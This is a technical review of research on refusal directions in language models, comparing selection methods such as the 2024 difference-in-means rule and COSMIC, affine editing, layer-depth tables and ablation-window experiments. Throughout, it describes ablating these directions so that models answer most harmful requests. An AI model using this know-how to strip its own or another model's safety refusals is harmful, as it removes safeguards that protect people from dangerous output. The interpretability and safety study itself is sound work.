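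First-token scoring makes little sense for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 different opening sentences for its chain of thought about an identity theft request. The average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1 when the sentence presented the model as trying to work out how someone might commit the crime, and 0.00 when it said that someone was asking how to commit it. Because both sentences began with "Okay, so", the first token was the same whether the model went on to comply or refuse.

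These problems can make the search choose a worse candidate than it otherwise might, or find none in a model that refuses in an unusual way. They do not undermine the main 2024 result, because the group tested each selected direction on complete replies to new prompts.

### Choosing a layer by hand

Marshall and colleagues instead had Llama 3 70B judge whether each reply was a refusal, and gave it five worked examples. In one example, a chatbot says that it has no favourite food because it can't eat, and the correct answer is that this is not a refusal. The 2024 metric would wrongly count the reply as a refusal because it begins with "I", and a search for refusal phrases would do the same because it contains "I can't".

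The group's intervention, affine concept editing, also differs from directional ablation. Ablation sets the projection onto the refusal direction to zero, which assumes that zero means "no refusal". Harmless prompts may actually have an average projection well away from zero. Affine editing uses this average as its reference point:

x′ = x − proj(x) + proj(ν) + αr

Here proj is the part of a vector that lies along r, ν is the mean activation on harmless prompts, and α sets the strength. Suppose the harmless mean has a projection of 2 and the harmful mean a projection of 6. Ablation changes an activation's projection from 5 to 0. Affine editing changes it to 2 if α is 0, and to 6 if α is 1.

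Marshall and colleagues took their vectors only from the last token of the prompt and edited the output of a single layer. They inspected the results by eye and chose a layer near the middle of each model, where the edit worked best. Poor choices either had no effect or made the model produce nonsense.

Because removal and addition both happen at one layer, the choice of layer is better evidence of where an intervention works than the 2024 ablation score is. The evidence is still fairly weak. The group chose the layer by eye, so another researcher could not reproduce the choice exactly, and it gives no scores for the layers it rejected. If the group looked mainly near the middle, that would also explain why it found its best layer there.

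*EmoRSS* (2026), a method for reducing unnecessary refusals of emotionally worded requests, automates the choice of layer without intervening on the model. It trains a probe at each layer to distinguish requests that the model refuses from requests that it answers, and selects the layer with the highest ROC-AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random refused request above a random answered one. The layer where refusal is easiest to detect could easily come after the layers that produced it, and intervening on a direction that predicts refusal there might not change the reply.

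### COSMIC: comparing activations instead of words

COSMIC keeps the grid of difference-in-means candidates, with five token positions per layer, but scores them without using the output tokens. The idea is that adding a good refusal direction to harmless prompts should make the model's internal activations resemble those on harmful prompts, and ablating it from harmful prompts should make them resemble those on harmless ones.

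To choose where to measure the resemblance, Siu and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between activations on harmful and harmless training prompts at every layer. They keep the 10% of layers where it is lowest, which gives eight evaluation layers in an 80-layer model. They argue that these layers carry the strongest refusal signal and probably come after the point where the model forms it. The method uses these layers only to measure a candidate's effect. The candidate comes from a different layer, and researchers generally apply it at other layers too.

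For each candidate, the method then collects four mean activations for the first output token at the evaluation layers:

- a, from harmless prompts without intervention
- a₊, from harmless prompts with the candidate added
- b, from harmful prompts without intervention
- b₋, from harmful prompts with the candidate ablated

It joins the vectors from the different evaluation layers end to end and computes

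score = cos(a₊, b) + cos(a, b₋)

The first term is high if adding the candidate direction makes harmless prompts look harmful, and the second is high if ablating it makes harmful prompts look harmless. The method selects the candidate with the highest total.

As an invented example with one evaluation layer, suppose a = (4, 1) and b = (2, 3), which have a cosine of 0.74. If adding a candidate moves a to (2.5, 2.5), its cosine with the original b is 0.98. If ablating the candidate moves b to (3.5, 1.5), its cosine with the original a is 0.99. The candidate's total score is 1.97. A candidate that changes neither vector would get 0.74 for both terms, for a total of 1.48.

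COSMIC takes two of its filters from the 2024 rule, discarding candidates from the last 20% of layers and those with a KL score above 0.1. Siu and colleagues added a third filter, which applies only to candidates from the last token position, because of a false peak in Llama-3.1 70B. When they scored affine ablation in this model, candidates from the other four positions scored highest between layers 25 and 35. Scores at the last position kept rising beyond those layers, although these later candidates may not change whether the model refuses.

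Siu and colleagues suggest that an edit at the last token strongly affects the activations for the first output token because the two are close. The formula for affine editing points to a more specific reason. With α = 0, the edit moves the harmful mean exactly onto the harmless mean at the layer and token where the candidate originated. A measurement at nearly the same place will therefore show an almost perfect match, whether or not later layers use the information.

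The filter finds the best-scoring layer for each of the other four positions and takes the median. If those layers were 26, 28, 30 and 34, the median would be 29. It computes one median for ablation and another for addition, and discards a last-token candidate if its layer is above both. The filter is sensible, but using it as evidence about depth is somewhat circular because it relies on the other positions peaking at the right layer.

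On ordinary prompts, COSMIC usually controlled refusal about as well as the 2024 rule, sometimes slightly worse, and often chose the same layer or a neighbouring one. This agreement is reassuring because the two methods measure different things, but they choose from the same candidates, so any flaw in the difference in means affects both.

Gemma 2 27B shows what can go wrong without an induction condition. With ordinary ablation and addition, COSMIC selected a candidate from layer 0 in this model. Like the layer-0 candidates in Llama-3, this one must be a zero vector. Adding or ablating it changes nothing, and each term of the score is simply the cosine between a and b. Siu and colleagues note that harmful and harmless activations are abnormally similar in Gemma 2 27B, which would give a do-nothing candidate a total close to the maximum of 2. As one would expect, the selected candidate had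 practically no effect on the model's replies. The 2024 rule would have rejected a zero vector, because harmless prompts that the model normally answers have a negative refusal metric. (That rule found no usable direction in this model either.)

### When the model refuses everything

COSMIC's advantage is clearest when replies carry no information. Siu and colleagues gave models a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request, telling them to answer every request with the same refusal sentence. When asked for the three primary colours, a model then replied that it couldn't fulfil the request.

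Output-based scoring cannot work when an instruction tells the model to refuse everything. Every harmless prompt already gets a refusal, so even a vector that does nothing passes the induction condition. Ablation scores would be informative only if ablation could override the instruction, and evidence suggests it mostly cannot. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating safety refusal directions in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B suppressed refusals of harmful requests but had little effect when an instruction told the models to refuse everything.

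In the first version of the COSMIC test, only the validation prompts included the system prompt, so the candidate directions were computed without it. Across six models and two kinds of intervention, COSMIC selected the same layer and token position as before in 10 of 12 cases. One of the two exceptions was Gemma 2 27B, where it selected a different candidate from the same layer, layer 0. When the researchers tested the selected directions without the system prompt, the results were almost unchanged.

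In the second version, the training prompts also included the system prompt, which affected both the candidates and the choice between them. The share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5 72B answered under ordinary ablation fell from 89% in the first version to 17%. In Llama-3.1 8B it rose from 63% to 84%, and Siu and colleagues do not explain why.

The COSMIC paper concludes that refusal remains linearly separable inside the model even when the output gives no sign of it, and that COSMIC could help auditors detect a model's real intentions. The first version of the test, in which the model is instructed to refuse both harmful and harmless prompts, does show that the selection step is robust. But the conclusion about refusal seems too strong, because the model refuses both sets of prompts, which still differ in whether the request is harmful. The activations that COSMIC separates may therefore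 represent harmfulness, or a safety refusal that would have happened without the instruction.

### Whether "necessary" and "sufficient" are the right words

Arditi and colleagues call the refusal direction necessary and sufficient for refusal, and Wang and colleagues interpret ablation and addition in the same way. The direction is considered necessary because removing it stops refusal, and sufficient because adding it causes refusal. Both words suggest more than the scores can establish, although they are natural to use within the 2024 experiment.

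The selection rule sets a low threshold for sufficiency and none for necessity. A candidate counts as sufficient if its mean log-odds on 32 harmless prompts is above 0. For necessity, the rule takes the lowest ablation score available, however high it is. It could therefore return a "refusal direction" even in a model where ablating any candidate left most refusals intact. The evidence that a direction matters for refusal comes from the later tests on held-out prompts.

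Whether a direction is "sufficient" can also depend on how far researchers shift the activations along it. The directions that Joad and colleagues compared differed mainly below full strength, where those for safety and content policy raised refusal more steeply than those for incomplete or impossible requests. The 2024 rule shifts the activations by the distance between the two means, which differs from one candidate to the next.

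A vector can also cause refusal without representing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that adding a harmfulness direction to harmless prompts often makes models refuse, though less reliably than adding the refusal direction. The models probably refuse because the added direction makes them treat the requests as harmful. A harmfulness direction could therefore pass the induction condition, so a high induction score does not show whether a candidate represents harmfulness or refusal.

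A different problem with necessity is that it holds only for the kind of refusal tested. Wang and colleagues ablated directions that were needed for safety refusals but were largely irrelevant to refusals the model was instructed to make. Even for safety refusals, a necessary direction need not be unique. Wang and colleagues extracted directions in three ways, by clustering the activation differences and by two standard methods for finding the main directions in a set of vectors. All three gave good control over safety refusals in Qwen2.5 3B, and two did in Llama-3.1 8B. One direction was enough each time, and using up to five at once added little.

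Two distinct directions may each pass both tests but play different roles in refusal, because later layers can link them. For example, one might lead the model to produce the other.

A single direction accounts for refusal least well in reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablation made all four of their reasoning models more compliant, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models and typically with a relative loss of 5% to 30% on reasoning benchmarks. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that ablation-style steering had less effect when the original chain of thought was kept fixed, and that a compliant chain of thought written under steering continued to influence the reply after the steering was switched off. Refusal in these models depends partly on the text the model has already written, and no score based on a single vector and the first token can measure that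 dependence.

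## How deep the selected directions lie

Layer numbers are hard to compare between models because some models have far more layers than others. Dividing the layer index by the number of layers gives the relative depth. For layer 14, this is 0.50 in Gemma 7B, which has 28 layers, and 0.18 in Llama-3 70B, which has 80.

### Layer numbers that differ by one

Papers also number layers differently. Arditi and colleagues read activations at the start of a layer. They count layers from 0 in their results but from 1 in their equations, so layer 12 in the results is layer 13 in the equations.

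Marshall and colleagues edited the output of a layer instead. The output of layer 14 is the input of layer 15, because nothing changes the residual stream in between. Two papers can therefore use the same vector while one reports layer 14 and the other layer 15. Siu and colleagues avoided this problem by listing all their results as layer inputs. Epifantsev and colleagues number layers from 1. Their layer 11 is layer 10 in the 2024 numbering if the activations come from the start of the layer, and layer 11 if they come from the end.

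A shift of one layer changes the relative depth by about 0.01 in an 80-layer model and by about 0.06 in Gemma 2B, which has 18 layers. A one-layer difference between two papers means little unless both use the same layer numbering.

Some papers choose a relative depth in advance instead of searching for the best layer. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) takes its refusal directions from relative depths of 0.36, 0.625 and 0.75, and its steering experiments add refusal at layer 14 in both models. These depths are assumptions, so they don't show where the best direction lies.

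### The 13 models of 2024

Here are the directions that Arditi and colleagues selected, from the shallowest to the deepest:

| Model | Source layer | Relative depth | Token position | Ablation score | Induction score | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 21 of 80 | 0.26 | -1 | −4.6 | 5.2 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 of 80 | 0.31 | -5 | −7.8 | 0.1 | 0.021 |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 of 32 | 0.38 | -5 | −9.7 | 7.7 | 0.064 |
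| Llama-2 7B | 14 of 32 | 0.44 | -1 | −5.3 | 5.9 | 0.073 |
| Gemma 7B | 14 of 28 | 0.50 | -1 | −12.2 | 6.9 | 0.091 |
| Qwen 7B | 17 of 32 | 0.53 | -1 | −5.4 | 1.1 | 0.069 |
| Gemma 2B | 10 of 18 | 0.56 | -2 | −14.4 | 6.7 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 14B | 23 of 40 | 0.58 | -1 | −5.1 | 1.6 | 0.014 |
| Yi 34B | 37 of 60 | 0.62 | -1 | −11.1 | 1.9 | 0.069 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 of 24 | 0.63 | -1 | −4.4 | 1.6 | 0.077 |
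| Yi 6B | 20 of 32 | 0.63 | -5 | −6.7 | 2.0 | 0.046 |
| Llama-2 13B | 26 of 40 | 0.65 | -1 | −4.4 | 2.8 | 0.092 |
| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | 0.78 | -1 | −4.2 | 1.9 | 0.034 |

The median relative depth is 0.56, and 10 of the 13 directions come from the middle third of their model. "Middle layers" is therefore a fair description, though the spread is wide. The other three directions come from the three largest models, which have 80 layers each. Two are from early layers and one is from a late layer, so larger models do not consistently have earlier or later directions.

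Relative depth also varies within a model family. From the smallest Llama-2 model to the largest, the directions come from layers 14, 26 and 21, or relative depths of 0.44, 0.65 and 0.26. The results for the two smaller models would have been a poor guide to the largest.

Training methods might account for some of the spread. Arditi and colleagues classify the Qwen and Yi models as aligned by fine-tuning, and the Gemma and Llama models as aligned by preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse replies. The average relative depth is 0.62 in the first group and 0.44 in the second. But the groups also differ in developer and base model, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of training.

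### How much the selection rule contributes

The 2024 rule excludes the last fifth of the layers, which by itself shifts the results away from the end. A random choice among the remaining layers would land in the middle third about 42% of the time, or in five or six of 13 models. If the first fifth never yields a usable direction, the figure rises to 56%, or about seven models. The actual count of ten is modestly higher than both estimates, but models from the same family are not independent evidence.

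Qwen 72B's result is the one the cut-off most plausibly affected. The rule allowed layers up to 63 and selected layer 62. The ablation score of −4.2 is also the weakest of the 13, corresponding to about a 1.4% chance that a reply still opens with a refusal token. With a higher cut-off, the rule might well have selected a later layer. But when Siu and colleagues ran the same rule on Qwen2.5 72B, a newer model with the same number of layers, it selected layer 50, well below the limit.

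The direction for Llama-3 70B, at layer 25 and token position -5, only just passed the induction test. In Siu and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1 70B, an updated version of the model, the 2024 rule chose the same layer and position. This makes it less likely that the layer chosen for Llama-3 70B was an accident of the validation prompts.

They also reran the rule on two of the original models, Llama-3 8B and Gemma 7B, and got the same layer and token position as in 2024. The Gemma result is reassuring because its KL score was only just under the limit. However, both groups drew their prompts from the same datasets, so the reruns show only that the choice holds for a new sample of similar prompts.

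### One model, several methods

Siu and colleagues list the layers that five methods selected. The methods differ in how they score candidate directions and how they intervene on the model. Ordinary interventions are directional ablation and activation addition. Affine editing, the method of Marshall and colleagues, sets an activation's refusal component to a reference value. A dash means there is no result.

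| Model | Layers | Ordinary, 2024 scoring | Ordinary, COSMIC | Affine, 2024 scoring | Affine, COSMIC | Affine, chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 32 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 32 | 11 | 10 | – | 14 | – |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 80 | 25 | 25 | 41 | 32 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 19 | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80 | 50 | 49 | 57 | 57 | – |
| Gemma 7B | 28 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 18 | 14 |
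| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 24 | – |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | – | 0 | – | 21 | – |

With ordinary interventions, the selected layer barely depends on the scoring method. In the seven models where the 2024 scoring and COSMIC both found a direction, their chosen layers differ by at most one, even in the three models where they chose different token positions.

The type of intervention makes a larger difference. In all seven models, COSMIC selected a layer one to eight layers later with affine editing than with ordinary interventions. The 2024 scoring shows no such consistent shift. It selected the same layer for both interventions in three models, but in Llama-3.1 70B the layer moved from 25 to 41 (a relative depth of 0.31 to 0.51).

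A likely reason is that ordinary ablation erases the direction at every layer, while Siu and colleagues apply affine editing only at the source layer. Layers after the edit can write the refusal component back into the residual stream, and a later edit leaves fewer layers that can do this. The source layer therefore has to both yield a good vector and be a good place to intervene.

Llama-3.1 70B has no single correct source layer, because the suitable layer depends on the method. The model answered about 85% of the harmful test requests with COSMIC's choice of layer 25 and ordinary ablation, and 78% with layer 32 and affine editing.

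Changing the prompts can also change which layer is selected. Siu and colleagues computed one set of candidate directions while a system prompt told the model to refuse everything. With these candidates and ordinary interventions, COSMIC still chose layer 25 in Llama-3.1 70B, but its choice moved from layer 23 to 18 in Gemma 2 9B and from 49 to 58 in Qwen2.5 72B. Gemma 2 9B had looked like the most stable model in the table, with every method choosing layer 23 or 24, but that stability evidently depended on computing the candidates from ordinary prompts.

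### The failure in Gemma 2 27B

The candidate at layer 0 in the table is a zero vector, so it is not evidence of a very early refusal direction. With this vector, the model therefore answered none of the harmful requests and refused only about 2% of the harmless ones.

With affine editing, COSMIC instead chose layer 21 of 46, a relative depth of 0.46. Gemma 2 27B then answered 53% of the harmful requests when the researchers removed the direction and refused 76% of the harmless ones when they added it. So the model has a partly effective direction near the middle, which COSMIC missed when scoring candidates with ordinary interventions. To be useful, a table of source layers therefore also has to record whether each direction works.

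### Source layers in newer models

Newer Gemma models cause similar problems. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested whether models recognise replies that an attacker had started for them. As part of this work they selected refusal directions in eight models:

| Model | Source layer | Relative depth | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 11 of 28 | 0.39 | below 0.1 |
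| Llama-3.1 8B | 12 of 32 | 0.38 | below 0.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 20 of 36 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18 of 36 | 0.50 | below 0.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 26 of 40 | 0.65 | below 0.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22 of 34 | 0.65 | 5.65 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41 of 48 | 0.85 | 1.81 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 of 62 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The four directions that met the usual KL limit of 0.1 lie at depths between 0.38 and 0.65, similar to most of those from 2024. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim accepted the direction for Qwen3 4B under a looser limit of 0.5. No candidate met even that limit in the Gemma 3 models, so they took the one that reduced refusal most, regardless of its side effects.

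The result for Gemma 3 12B is the least comparable. The 2024 rule could not have selected a direction at a depth of 0.85 because it limits the search to the lower 80% of the layers. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim describe their search as covering the upper 80%, which includes the late layers that the original cut-off was meant to exclude. The KL score of 1.81 is also 18 times the usual limit. Ablating this direction may reduce refusal by disrupting the model generally or by suppressing the words that begin refusals, so the result is weak evidence that Gemma 3 12B represents refusal at a late layer.

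Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim observe that the source layer number grows with model depth. This does not hold within Gemma 3, where the direction comes from layer 41 in the 48-layer model but layer 31 in the 62-layer model.

The evidence for Llama-3.1 8B is much more consistent. With ordinary interventions, the 2024 rule selected layer 11 and COSMIC selected layer 10 in Siu and colleagues' experiment, while Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim arrived at layer 12. Epifantsev and colleagues instead contrasted refused and answered prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and found the peak at layer 11. Given the differences in numbering, these results are practically the same.

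*Refusal Steering* (2025) found a much later peak when examining refusals on sensitive topics in Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a 48-layer reasoning model. The correlation between activations' projections and a refusal score peaked at 0.835 in layer 42, a relative depth of 0.88. The paper concludes that refusal mechanisms operate mainly in the upper layers. However, refusal may be easiest to detect well after the layers that produce it. The study also differs from the 2024 experiment in its topics, type of model and method of computing vectors, so the late peak does not directly contradict the idea that refusal originates in the middle layers.

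### The same layer in other languages

If the source layer depended on the words of English refusals, it would probably change with the language. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated the 2024 prompts into 13 other languages and computed candidate directions for each language. They compared the refusal direction from one language with the candidates from another at every layer and token position.

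The similarity peaked around layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3.1 8B, layers 15 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B and layers 19 to 23 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B. These layers are close to those that other groups selected using English prompts alone. The directions also transferred between languages. Ablating a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts raised compliance to around 90% or more in the languages where the models normally refuse. Compliance also rose substantially in Yoruba, where the models already answered more than half of the harmful requests; in Gemma 2 9B, for example, it rose from about 58% to over 90%.

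The similarity peaks show that languages use similar directions at matching layers, but not that refusal originates at those layers. A direction taken from layer 12 in English will tend to match layer 12 in German best, because both come from the same stage of processing. A direction taken from layer 20 might likewise produce a peak near layer 20.

Harmful and harmless prompts also separated less clearly in other languages than in English at the layer used for extraction. In Llama-3.1 8B, the silhouette score, which measures how distinct two clusters are and has a maximum of 1, was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.24 for German, Thai and Chinese. So two languages can have nearly parallel refusal directions at the same depth even when the model separates harmful from harmless prompts much better in one of them.

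### The size of the difference does not explain the middle layers

The selected layers might simply be those where harmful and harmless activations differ most. To check this, researchers cannot compare the raw lengths of the difference-in-means vectors, since activations generally grow from layer to layer. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, therefore divide the length of each vector by the average length of the activations at its layer:

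relative size at layer l = ‖r⁽ˡ⁾‖ / μ⁽ˡ⁾

For example, a difference of length 4 among activations of length 20 has a relative size of 0.2. At a later layer, a difference of length 6 among activations of length 60 is longer, but its relative size is only 0.1.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem trained three base models to refuse harmful requests, using several training methods. With plain fine-tuning and with ORPO, a form of preference optimisation, the relative size peaked at layers 22 to 27 in Llama-3.1 8B and 22 to 30 in Qwen3 8B. Most of these layers are in the last third of the model, though the researchers call them mid-layers. Other groups selected directions from around layers 10 to 12 and layer 18 in the chat versions of the same models, well before these peaks.

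The training differs between the two sets of models, so the gap is only suggestive evidence. Siu and colleagues' results suggest the same thing, though. Many of their selected directions come from layers where the mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts are almost parallel. The selection methods evidently do more than find the layer with the largest difference. A small difference can control refusal if later layers respond strongly to it.

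The experiment is also a better test of whether training affects depth than the comparison between the 2024 families, because each set of models started from the same base. Plain fine-tuning and ORPO gave peaks in the same range in Llama and Qwen, which does not support the idea that preference optimisation moves refusal to earlier layers. Adding written reasoning to the training examples had a larger effect, with the relative size in those versions of both models rising gradually through the layers without a sharp peak.

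### Why the middle layers might work best

The usual explanation is that early layers have not yet combined the words of a request into its overall meaning, while late layers are already computing which words to output. A general refusal signal would then be available mainly in the middle layers. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation, but mostly on a few layers or in single models.

In Llama-3.1 8B, Wang, Wang and colleagues found that ablating the selected direction reduced the refusal rate from 99% to 2% and left other abilities nearly unchanged. Ablating a candidate from layer 3 reduced the rate only to 55%, and the score on a set of science questions fell from 52.4 to 32.8. This early candidate seems to have affected refusal partly by damaging the model. They also tried a candidate from layer 12 at a different token position, but the model still refused every request, so a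 suitable layer is not enough to make a candidate work.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* tests this more directly by ablating features at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Removing the features for content-safety refusals had almost no effect at layer 9 but a clear effect at layer 20, which fits the source layers of 23 and 24 that Siu and colleagues report for the model. But removing the features for refusals in which the model cites its own nature already had a moderate effect at layer 9. The early-layer explanation may therefore hold for harmful content but not for every kind of refusal. Because the paper tested only three layers, the effect on safety refusals could have begun anywhere between layers 10 and 20.

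Arditi and colleagues took refusal directions from four chat models and compared them with activations in the corresponding base models, which had not yet learned to refuse. In both the base and chat models, activations on harmful prompts aligned with the direction much more than activations on harmless prompts did. Chat training therefore seems to reuse a representation that the base model already had. If so, the source layer may partly reflect the depth at which a model identifies what a text is about, whether or not it goes on to refuse.

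The evidence on late layers comes partly from concepts other than refusal. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested the common practice of steering at the middle layer, using prompts with a one-word answer, such as the next day in a list of weekdays. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, adding a vector at the middle layer had no effect on these weekday-style sequences, but adding one at layer 24 worked well. A small trained network could recover the answer from layer 5 with 91% accuracy, so the earlier layers already contained it, but not yet in a form that the model's output step could turn into the right word.

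Steering towards one particular word therefore works best near the end of the model, which shows that the middle is not the best place to steer every concept. It also supports Arditi and colleagues' reason for excluding late candidates, namely that these might only control the opening word of a refusal. For refusal, Billa found that harmful and harmless prompts were already almost perfectly separable at the middle layer of Llama-3.2 1B.

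There may be no clear boundary between layers that represent meaning and layers that prepare words. Epifantsev and colleagues estimated at each layer which word Llama-3.1 8B would produce next, and found that the probability of a refusal opening rose gradually from about layer 11. The selected directions come from almost the same layer. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the content-safety features at layer 31 also began to affect the other kind of refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* interprets this as a sign that layer 31 carries the wording of refusals. The confidence interval for the effect runs from 0.05 to 1.35, so its size is very uncertain.

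The selection method offers another explanation, since a candidate added at a late layer has fewer layers left to act on it. The 2024 scores are consistent with this. All six directions deeper than the median have induction scores below 3, while five of the other seven have scores above 5. But five of the six deeper directions come from Qwen or Yi models, so the pattern could equally reflect a difference between model families.

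Comparing candidate directions cannot separate the effect of the layer from the effect of the vector. Adding the same vector at many layers would show how much the layer matters.

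## The layer a direction comes from and the layers where it acts

Researchers can separate the effect of a vector from the effect of the layer where it is applied by keeping the vector fixed and changing where they remove or add it. In a hypothetical model given a harmful prompt, layer 3 adds 2 to the projection onto the refusal direction, layer 4 adds 3, and no other layer changes the projection. Layer 5 triggers a refusal if the projection is 4 or more.

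| Where researchers ablate | Projection that reaches layer 5 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2 + 3 = 5 | Refusal |
| After layer 2 | 0 + 2 + 3 = 5 | Refusal |
| After layer 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | No refusal |
| After layer 4 | 0 | No refusal |
| After layer 5 | 5 | Refusal |
| After every layer | 0 | No refusal |
| After every layer except layer 4 | 0 + 3 = 3 | No refusal |

A single ablation works only between the first layer that writes the direction and the layer that reads it. Ablating after layer 2 removes nothing because the direction has not been written yet, and by the end of layer 5, that layer has already triggered the refusal.

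The source layer can be one that neither writes the direction nor reads it. Nothing in this model removes the direction once it is in the residual stream, so the difference in means points the same way after layer 4, layer 10 or layer 20. Researchers could take the vector from layer 10, which does neither, and stop the refusal by ablating that vector everywhere.

Addition works at a different set of layers than ablation. Adding 5 along the direction on a harmless prompt causes a refusal after any layer up to layer 4. The residual stream carries the added vector forward to layer 5, so addition works even after layers 1 and 2, where ablation does nothing.

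Real models can depart from this pattern if a later component cancels the added vector or blocks its effect. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* seems to show such a case. In its experiments, a persona direction suppressed refusal. Adding the refusal direction back at late layers partly restored refusal, but adding it back at early layers did not. Removing the persona direction in a window of late layers restored refusal to its normal level.

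### Ablating only a few layers

Andy Arditi explained in the discussion under the April 2024 forum post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* that the group ablated the direction at every layer for simplicity. If a model can never represent the direction, any change in behaviour must come from the direction's absence. But the group had noticed that ablating at two or three middle layers could work just as well.

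Arditi tested this on Qwen 1.8B, which has 24 layers, by ablating the direction from a starting layer through the last layer, for every possible starting layer. Starting at layer 0 or at about layer 14 gave similar results, so the earlier ablations contributed little. Starting after about layer 17 hardly reduced refusal. Ablating only at layers 14 to 17 worked roughly as well as ablating at every layer.

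The result suggests that the layers that read the direction are in or just after this window. It does not show which layers write it, because an ablation at layer 14 removes everything that has built up along the direction by then, whether it came from layer 13 or layer 5. Layers after 17 may also write along the direction, but if they do, this evidently doesn't stop the model from answering harmful requests. Layer 15, the source layer that the 2024 rule selected for this model, is inside the window.

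Another forum user tried narrow windows on Qwen and Qwen2.5 models and got weaker results. Ablating the direction at one to three layers had minimal effect, and only windows of seven or more layers came close to the effect of ablating it at every layer.

This user centred each window on the source layer, which might explain part of the disagreement. In Qwen 1.8B, a three-layer window centred on layer 15 covers layers 14 to 16 and misses layer 17. A five-layer window would cover all four of Arditi's layers, so centring alone does not explain the seven-layer minimum. Models with more layers may need wider windows. Both reports are informal and lack the detail to settle the question.

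More systematic evidence shows that ablating a direction at a single layer can be enough to suppress refusal if researchers choose the layer for this purpose. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 4B, Phi-4 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2. They computed a candidate direction at the last prompt token for every layer, then ablated each one only at the start of its own layer. Judging from the published success rates, ablation at the best layer led the models to give harmful replies to roughly 85% to 96% of harmful requests. These figures may be slightly too high because the researchers used the test prompts to choose the best layer.

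The 2024 rule scores each candidate direction by ablating it at every layer, so it can select one from a layer where a single ablation works poorly, like layer 10 in the invented model. That may be another reason the forum user's narrow windows had so little effect.

### Leaving one layer out

In July 2026 a researcher posted a replication of the 2024 experiment on Llama-3.1 8B that tested whether layer 12 is special. If it is, ablating the refusal direction at every layer except layer 12 should work less well than ablating it at all layers.

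The researcher began with 550 harmful prompts, kept the 297 that the model refused, and matched them with the same number of harmless prompts from Alpaca. The activations came from the end-of-turn marker. A sweep of single-layer ablations had the largest effect at layer 12, so this became the "master" layer. The researcher then compared three interventions on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench:

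- Ablating layer 12's direction at all 32 layers stopped refusal on 97% of the prompts.
- Ablating each layer's own direction at that layer also stopped refusal on 97%.
- Ablating each layer's own direction everywhere except at layer 12 stopped refusal on 98%.

All three success rates are almost at the maximum, so they could hardly have revealed a difference. The researcher nonetheless concluded that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary. Inspection showed that the few replies still counted as refusals were answers that contained a word from the refusal list, such as "cannot" in a sentence about waste disposal.

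The average refusal scores differ more, at −3.67 for layer 12's direction and about −1 for the other two interventions. If these scores are log-odds, like the 2024 refusal metric, they correspond to chances of about 2% and 27% that a reply opens with a refusal token. Layer 12's direction therefore seems to suppress refusal more thoroughly than the layers' own directions, even though all three interventions changed nearly every reply.

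Leaving out layer 12 is also a weak test of redundancy. In the invented model, neither layer 3 nor layer 4 writes enough on its own to reach the threshold of 4, so refusal needs both layers and they are not redundant. Yet the model still doesn't refuse if we skip the ablation after layer 4, because the ablation after layer 3 has already removed part of the signal.

The same reasoning applies to Llama-3.1 8B. Because the direction is ablated just before and just after the skipped point, only one layer can write it after the first ablation, and only the next layer can read it before the second ablation removes it. The model would still refuse only if the first of these layers wrote enough of the direction and the second could act on it immediately.

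Neighbouring layers may also have nearly the same direction, as the results of Wollschläger and colleagues suggest. Suppose the directions at layers 12 and 13 have a cosine similarity of 0.95. Ablating layer 13's direction then removes 0.95², or about 90%, of any signal along layer 12's direction. If layer 12 is skipped, most of this signal is therefore still removed one layer later.

A stronger test would leave a wide block of layers untouched, such as layers 8 to 16, or ablate the direction in only a narrow block. If several separate depths could each produce a refusal, ablating at one of them should leave the others working. But in the four models Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues tested, ablating at a single layer at the right depth stopped most refusals, which counts against that kind of redundancy.

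### Which components write the direction

Since the residual stream is a running sum, researchers can calculate how much each component contributes to the projection onto the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues identified the eight attention heads in Qwen 1.8B this way, but the calculation does not show whether the model would still refuse without those heads.

Earlier work on Llama-2 7B shows why the distinction matters. Arditi and collaborators had found a set of attention heads that could induce refusal. They then used activation patching to replace the heads' outputs on a harmful prompt with their outputs from a harmless one, but the model still strongly refused. It also refused when they ablated the heads altogether. They could stop refusal only by extracting the average refusal signal from these heads and subtracting it.

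The heads were thus sufficient to cause refusal but not necessary for it. Disabling them removes only their own output, and other components can still supply enough of the signal for the model to refuse. Subtracting the signal can also offset what those other components contribute.

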